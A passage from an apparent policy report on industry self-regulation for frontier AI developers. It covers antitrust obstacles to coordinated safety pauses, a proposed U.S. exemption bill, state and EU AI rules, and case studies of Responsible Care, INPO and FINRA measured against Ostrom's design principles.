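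A fair hearing would also make penalties work better. Suppose monitors catch one breach in ten, and a hearing reduces wrongful findings from 5 to 1 per cent. In the five-firm game, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 40 to about 22, and an honest firm's expected loss falls from 2 to about 0.22. The penalty is still very large, but honest firms again have a reason to take part. But the hearing must not clear too many guilty firms. If it also halved the rate at which cheats are caught, the penalty would have to rise to 50.

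A panel would also need rules clear enough to apply. It could hardly rule on anything as broad as the Dumfries House Principles, but it could quickly determine whether a company has hired an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as the Joint Commitment's timetable requires.

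## Antitrust law, public regulation and the right to self-govern

A panel on which rivals judge and punish one another might break the law. Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside authorities let users organise, and her eighth is that small bodies work inside larger ones. Neither principle separated successes from failures well in the cases Cox and colleagues coded, but the seventh may matter more for frontier AI developers, because competition law could forbid the main agreement they would need.

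### Fishing rotas and cartels

In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used a lottery to end their fights over the best fishing sites. Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the sites and drew lots for starting places. They then moved along one site a day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. According to Ostrom, they deposited the signed list with the mayor and the local police. No official designed the rota, but national law gave the fishers' cooperative some authority over such arrangements.

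Cities and water companies around Pasadena, in southern California, got stronger backing from a court. They were pumping groundwater faster than the basin refilled, so they negotiated a cut of more than a quarter and asked the court to make it binding. It did so in 1944, and an official called a watermaster measured what each of them pumped.

Fishers and farmers do not always get this kind of support. In 1956, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of a Mississippi association of shrimpers and oystermen for fixing prices, although Congress had allowed fishers to market their catch jointly since 1934.

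The association broke the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they accept no justification for it. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the damage.

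A catch limit can benefit customers because it leaves more fish to sell next year. An agreement to slow AI development gives customers less, and most of its benefit goes to people outside the market who might otherwise suffer in a catastrophe. Courts applying the rule of reason can give little weight to that benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule of reason does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is dangerous.

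### Sharing warnings, slowing down and shutting out a defector

Sharing warnings about threats carries the least legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, including exchanges of incident reports, although companies should be wary of revealing prices or release dates. That may not be certain enough for a cautious company lawyer. According to the August 2026 analysis in Just Security, the law is too unclear for lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, and a legal review can take so long that busy researchers do not ask for one. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company that asks either agency for an opinion often waits months.

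The two agencies had faced the same fear about cybersecurity, and in April 2014 they announced that antitrust law did not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, so Congress added an exemption in December 2015. That exemption does not cover the present risks from AI.

Agreeing to slow down is much riskier, because it looks like a restriction of output. Felstead examines four versions of a coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023:

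1. Each company pauses voluntarily when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
2. The companies sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails. Courts could well treat this as illegal *per se*.
3. Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. The effect is similar, but objective tests by an independent auditor might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
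4. A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

METR could be the auditor in the third version, since it has already assessed four developers in the same month. However, none of the four has publicly promised to pause if another fails.

Subscribers have already sued over a case that falls somewhere between the first version and the second. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

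The plaintiffs must show that the companies had an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to find one merely because rivals behave alike. Public replies to an essay are stronger evidence of an agreement than similar behavior, but much weaker evidence than a contract. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

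Legal risk can undo an agreement even if no firm ever loses a case. In the five-firm game, each firm gains 2 units from full cooperation, so if joining the agreement brings each firm expected legal costs of more than 2 units, all of them do better without it.

Jointly punishing a company that refuses to slow down is the riskiest of the three. Lawyers call a collective refusal to deal with someone a group boycott. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers tried to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs by refusing to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, fined members who broke its rules and ran a tribunal for disputes, so it had much of what Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles call for. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal, calling the guild an "extra-governmental agency"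 and counting the private tribunals against it. AI developers that jointly cut off a company for distilling their models would be in a similar position.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could expel a company with less antitrust risk than Amazon, Google and Microsoft would run by agreeing to stop renting it computing power. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. But it left room for stricter treatment where a cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need.

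### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. It would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies. They could exchange information or assistance about certain risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks. The bill covers six:

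- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, distilling, developing or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
- AI giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- AI seriously disrupting critical infrastructure
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
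- unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers much of what could use up the margin of safety, but it leaves out public trust, so it would not protect companies that agreed on a rule mainly to preserve their industry's reputation.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company facing a lawsuit has to prove that it qualifies. It must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of what it did may have served any other purpose. This is a demanding test. OpenAI, for example, had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If two companies had agreed to hold back similar models for the same reasons, they might not have qualified.

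Before a joint delay, the companies must notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose. A court could also stop an agreement made in good faith if it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

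The Justice Department would have to keep these notices from the public. Secrecy is sensible when a notice describes an unrepaired flaw, but people affected by an agreement might then never learn that the agreement exists. That falls well short of Stern's principle that those affected should help make the rules.

The companion bill, H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. In late August, FastDemocracy's entry of the same title (2026) listed no further action. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill and had secured it at one point earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

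### Permission to cooperate but not to punish

The sponsors' one-page summary of the bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), says boycotts would stay illegal, along with price-fixing, market allocation and monopolisation. But in the bill itself, the clause that rules out boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The bill has no such clause for joint delays.

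Suppose four companies notify the Justice Department of a 60-day pause. A fifth refuses to join, so the four agree to stop selling it computing power. They could argue that the boycott is a way of "otherwise limiting" AI development to reduce a covered risk. The fifth company could answer that Congress meant to protect companies that restrain themselves, and that harming a competitor is a separate purpose. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the fifth company would be more likely to win. Few company lawyers would approve such a boycott.

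Under this reading, inferred from the text, Congress would let developers promise restraint but would not give them a secure right to punish anyone who refuses. In Ostrom's experiments, groups that could only talk did much worse than groups that agreed on their own fines.

Penalties that companies accept in advance may avoid the problem. Each company that joined a pause could deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if an auditor found a breach. In the five-firm game, a deposit of 5 would be enough if monitors caught half of all breaches and rarely accused honest firms. The deposits would not involve a boycott, and the companies could describe them in their notice. Under present law the companies could not rely on the deposits, because courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. A company that never signs would also have no deposit to lose, so any penalty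 for it would have to come from the government, or from customers and suppliers acting separately.

### Safety or protection for incumbents

Companies that want to slow down together are asking for permission to compete less, so suspicion is natural. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration went further and called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to make their market harder for others to enter (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

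This suspicion has good historical grounds. One of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with about 230 new members, who helped defeat the proposal to allow plastic conduit, which lost by four votes.

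Just Security replies that the bill's burden of proof and other safeguards would make abuse "highly unlikely", and that smaller developers outside the FMF would get the same protection. Its analysis comes from an interested party, since the authors belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. Google also supports the bill. But the analysis makes a strong practical argument. A statement from the agencies would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because private subscribers brought it.

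How much an antitrust exemption protects incumbents depends on whom the agreement restrains. If the leading companies delay only their own models, smaller rivals get time to catch up, though the leaders may still profit because they can spend less on the race while their customers keep paying. If the leaders instead set standards that outsiders have to meet, or withhold computing power from them, much more of the burden falls on the outsiders. An exemption for joint delays is therefore easier to defend than one for boycotts. But incumbents would need the power to boycott outsiders to enforce an agreement against them, and that is also the power they could most easily abuse.

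Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a statutory exemption, and the most common view was that the agencies should publish guidance instead. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Felstead describes one existing route, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under it, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that develop standards, and those that notify the antitrust agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss. SAFA might be able to use the act, but only if its procedures included openness, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. These requirements would answer some of SAFA's critics and resemble Ostrom's third and sixth principles. However, the provisions on standards protect the organisation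 but not the companies taking part. The act also excludes restrictions on output, so it would probably not cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

An American exemption would not protect a company from European competition law either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* indicates that Europe's top enforcer thinks competition among AI companies makes AI safer. Competition could have that effect if customers reward reliable models, but it gives companies much less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

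The case for protecting exchanges of threat information is therefore good. The case for protecting joint delays is weaker but still reasonable, and would be stronger if the public could see at least the length and general purpose of each delay.

### Public rules around company rules

A public rule avoids the antitrust problem, since a company that slows down because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Such a rule can also cover companies that would never join an agreement. Several governments already have rules for frontier developers, though most support promises that companies made individually.

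Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives a voluntary promise legal force. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promised to pause could therefore remove the promise before having to keep it.

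New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in much the same way, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office inside the state's financial regulator. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties are the clearest example of graduated sanctions for frontier developers, although even the higher amount is trivial for a company that earns billions.

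The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way of doing so. Companies that sign the code write their own frameworks, send the European Commission reports on their models and report serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

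The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary testing. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. A 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models. Just Security observes that several companies might accept longer reviews if their rivals did too, but antitrust fears would probably stop them from agreeing to this. The government can also act abruptly, as it did in 2026 when it placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls for 18 days.

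Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 would go further than any of these. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and the minimum wait before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also give the government power to block risky training. In September he had asked only for government mediation or a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman thought companies could start work without an exemption. The November outline would make a common waiting period law, so companies would not need antitrust protection to observe it.

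| Public rule or body | Legal force | Effect on self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; signing the code is optional | Recognises company frameworks and backs them up with large fines |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Backs up each company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Backs up company frameworks, with higher fines for repeat violations |
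| CAISI | Voluntary | Recognises self-regulation and adds government tests |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Would replace the companies' final say over risky training |

The state rules may not last. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored the House version of the antitrust exemption. If both bills passed, developers would be freer to cooperate, and states would have less power to hold them to their promises.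 *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senate negotiations on a separate AI safety bill had run into disagreements by September.

On this evidence, the seventh principle is met for rules a company makes for itself but largely unmet for rules that rivals make together. The eighth is also only partly met. California, New York and the EU each supervise individual companies, and none gives an industry body a formal role in enforcement. Frontier developers have no middle layer, like the Philippine irrigators' joint board, where they could agree on a common pace and hold one another to it. The federal version of SAFA might have provided one, but it stalled. Developers who set one up privately would lack clear protection from antitrust law.

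## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and securities

Unlike frontier AI developers, several American industries have an industry body between the individual firm and the government. Three of these industries can be used to test Ostrom's conditions on large companies. Chemical makers started Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme, after the Bhopal disaster. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Brokerage firms answer to FINRA, the model for SAFA.

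### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists firms should have, but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code called for continuing reductions of no specified size, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

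Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so when King and Lenox wrote.

To test whether the programme reduced pollution anyway, King and Lenox used the reports that American factories must file on the toxic chemicals they release. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

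The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than was typical for their industry. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than nonmembers, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left after 1990, which left little data for this comparison. The results do not show that membership made firms reduce pollution faster.

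Compared with earlier years, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that stayed out. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members would have thought the programme had succeeded.

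Dirty firms may have joined because they found it harder to improve, in which case the programme did not slow their progress. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They needed a factor that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. One factor they used was the circumstances of the firm's other plants. In an earlier version of the study, they give the example that pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more willing to join but would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. The method fails if a firm transfers cleaner technology between plants, and they ran statistical tests for this kind of problem.

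They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so members lost roughly three and a half years of progress. In the earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, several calculations showed increases of 7–9 per cent and none showed an average reduction. Both versions count against the programme, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

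King and Lenox suggest how joining could make a firm dirtier. If all members display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell clean firms from dirty ones and put less pressure on the dirty ones, which can then do less to limit their pollution. Overfishing reduces a fisherman's own future catch, whereas pollution does little harm to a chemical company unless it damages the industry's reputation.

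The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Using a second method, which matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. A plausible reason why accidents fell when pollution did not is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. In terms of the five-firm game, a firm that prevents explosions keeps much of the benefit.

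By 2002 the law required most of what the programme did. Quality Digest reports that only 25 per cent of Responsible Care then went beyond legal requirements, compared with 87 per cent in 1988, and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made third-party certification compulsory from 2005.

Third-party certification supplied the outside monitor that critics had asked for, but researchers have not detected a benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found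 no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect. Certifiers may also have mostly confirmed that firms had the right procedures, which many firms could show without emitting less.

The industry's own figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents. It gives no figures for non-members, and a comparison with non-members overturned the good impression of the 1990s.

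### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The industry founded INPO that December, and every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. It now has 22 members. A detailed account of its methods comes from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which saw INPO as a useful model for oil companies. At that time an inspection worked like this:

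1. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site. A third were its permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only.
2. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and one or two more reviewing what it had found.
3. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 and followed up on the company's plans to fix the problems.
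4. Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives alone and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

INPO gave about 40 per cent of sites a 1, slightly more a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the sites with a 1. One chief executive said the private session gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

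Bad grades also mean higher insurance premiums. The plants' owners insure themselves against damage and lost production through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It can look at the grades and charges less for well-rated sites. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably put its cover at risk. The insurer loses money if it trusts an inflated grade, so it has reason to want accurate ones. Premiums can also rise in small steps, without the other chief executives having to vote to punish a colleague.

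INPO describes its formal penalties in a part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If a member does not respond to a serious problem, INPO's head goes to the member's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company has not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

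The process can be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept at work. INPO helped bring about the dismissal of the company's leaders in 1988, more than three years later and after the plant had shut down. No body of AI developers has the means to remove a company's leaders.

The plants that INPO oversees also answer to a public regulator, the NRC, which can close them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, even reactors in the NRC's best category receive thousands of hours of inspection. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) presented INPO as a surprising success. Its title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at one plant would endanger them all. King and Lenox note that Rees thought three circumstances helped: there were few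 companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The oil spill commission drew the same lesson from failures elsewhere. From 2004, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

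The main objection to INPO is secrecy. Its reports go to the companies and, by agreement, to the NRC, but people who live near a plant cannot learn its grade. INPO says that employees speak frankly to inspectors only because the reports stay private. That is probably true of many employees, and INPO might also hesitate to give a low grade if neighbours and journalists could read it. INPO does well on Ostrom's version of the monitoring principle because its inspectors answer to the other companies, but its secrecy means it does badly on Stern's.

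### Why INPO's effect is hard to measure

American nuclear plants run far better than they did in 1979. INPO reports that the median plant now produces more than 93 per cent of its possible output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to record lows. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because every nuclear company joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem as a reason for studying chemicals instead of a more concentrated industry. If every chemical firm had joined Responsible Care, the fall in the industry's emissions would have looked like proof that the programme worked.

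The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with the same machines. Steady output is only indirect evidence of safety. A well-run plant breaks down less often, but a company can also keep output high by putting off a repair.

Serious accidents are too rare to settle whether INPO makes reactors safer. Suppose that each reactor would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident each year without INPO, and that INPO halves it. With 100 reactors over 40 years, the chance of no serious accident is about 37 per cent with INPO and 14 per cent without it. Forty years without one would therefore be only modest evidence that INPO works, because that record is less than three times as likely with INPO as without it.

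Nuclear power has also had at least one very near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Just before the discovery, the plant had the best possible rating on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators, and INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage.

The evidence that INPO worked is therefore mostly a plausible mechanism and a long period of improvement consistent with it. That is a reasonable basis for copying parts of the design, but it is much weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

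### FINRA's powers and record

Unlike the other two bodies, FINRA gets its authority from federal law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, which gives FINRA more than 3,000 members. A firm it expels loses most of its business, and a person it bars cannot work for any member. FINRA's examiners inspect firms according to the risk they pose, and it monitors trading by computer, processing an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024.

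A firm that disputes a charge gets a hearing before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Most cases settle before a hearing. The SEC also inspects FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the following record. The second row includes disgorgement, which means handing over the profits of wrongdoing.

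| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA uses lighter penalties far more often than expulsion, its heaviest, which it imposed on 19 firms in five years. It also closes many investigations with informal action or none, and the table omits these. Unlike INPO, FINRA names the firms and people it formally punishes, in a monthly list and a searchable database (FINRA 2025). Investors need this information to avoid dishonest brokers, whereas people who live near a nuclear plant can't move away at short notice.

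A regulator funded by fines has an incentive to convict. In Castellón, the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA's budget assumes no income from fines, and its board can spend the money only on a short list of purposes, such as training and better technology. Fines came to $74.2 million in 2025.

Critics accuse FINRA of being both too harsh and too lenient. Executives of small firms complain that it targets them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), which also quotes an analysis describing a "significant reining-in" of enforcement. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The firm counts differently from FINRA, so these figures are not comparable with those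 in the table. Total fines rose, but would have fallen by 15 per cent without a $26 million penalty against Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

These numbers cannot show whether FINRA is working, because fewer cases could mean that brokers behave better or that FINRA investigates less thoroughly. Membership is compulsory, so there are again no comparable firms outside FINRA. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. The SEC also missed it, so a second layer of supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be found.

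Giving a private body this much power also raises a legal objection. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could have put the firm out of business before the review was finished. A SAFA with legal authority over developers would probably need similar government review. A purely voluntary SAFA could expel a company more freely, but expulsion would harm the company much less.

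### The three industries against the eight principles

The verdicts below are inferences from this evidence. For collective choice, the table counts only the firms that have to follow the rules.

| Principle | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Partly met; many chemical firms stayed out | Met; every operator belongs | Met; the law requires membership |
| 2. Congruence | Weak; firms set their own targets | Largely met; common standards, and dues depend on the number of reactors | Partly met; small firms say the burden falls on them |
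| 3. Collective choice | Met | Met; chief executives sit on the board | Partly met; members elect some of the board, and the SEC approves rules |
| 4. Monitoring | Self-assessment until outside certification became compulsory in 2005 | Met; inspectors include staff from other companies | Met; professional examiners |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Unmet in the years studied; only gentle pressure and an unused power to expel | Met; peer pressure, premiums, approaches to the board, suspension | Met; from informal action to expulsion |
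| 6. Conflict resolution | Informal meetings | Private talks between executives | Met; hearings and appeals |
| 7. Right to organise | Met, within antitrust law | Met | Met, by statute |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Weak; public pollution rules had no formal link to it | Met; the NRC stands behind it | Met; the SEC stands behind it |
| Results | More pollution than similar non-members, but fewer accidents | Large improvement, cause uncertain | Thousands of penalties, effect on misconduct unknown |

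INPO and Responsible Care both had collective choice and the right to organise, so these principles cannot explain why INPO seems to have done better. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO has outside inspectors, penalties that rise and a public regulator that can close plants. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, similarly finds that effective programmes combine outside coercion, impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules.

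This agrees only partly with the evidence from villages. In the cases that Cox and colleagues coded, accountable monitors were among the clearest signs of success, but nesting was among the weakest. A public regulator may matter more for large companies than for villages because most of the people the companies harm are outsiders, whom they have little reason to protect voluntarily. The disappointing results of certification also suggest that monitoring achieves little when a bad report has few consequences. This is what we would expect if the principles work in clusters, as Baggio and colleagues propose.

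These three cases cannot establish that Ostrom's principles explain why self-regulation succeeds or fails. INPO and Responsible Care differ on at least four principles at once, and also in the number of firms, the strength of competition and the kind of harm, any of which could explain the contrast. FINRA adds little because nobody knows what brokers would do without it. Responsible Care also reduced chemical accidents without inspectors or serious penalties, which is hard to square with the view that self-regulation needs them.

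Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, a small chance of catastrophe and a reputation that all the companies share. But in the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists reasons why other industries would struggle to copy nuclear power's approach: electricity companies mostly serve their own regions and compete little, they use almost identical technology, and they have no trade secrets to protect from one another. It would be hard for Google to lend engineers to inspect OpenAI for 18 months, because the two companies compete and have trade secrets to protect.

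The annual meeting of chief executives would be easier to copy, because it reveals each company's grade but not its methods. METR has already assessed four developers in the same month and could supply the grades. But the developers have no substitute for the insurer and the regulator, which make a bad grade expensive.

Chemicals and securities differ from AI mainly in that outsiders can measure harm more easily. The law required factories to report their emissions, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. FINRA's examiners can compare a broker's trades with detailed rules, and cheated customers usually notice their losses eventually. Inspectors of an AI developer have to judge how a model might behave in situations that have not yet happened, and the company may have replaced the model by the time they agree on a test.
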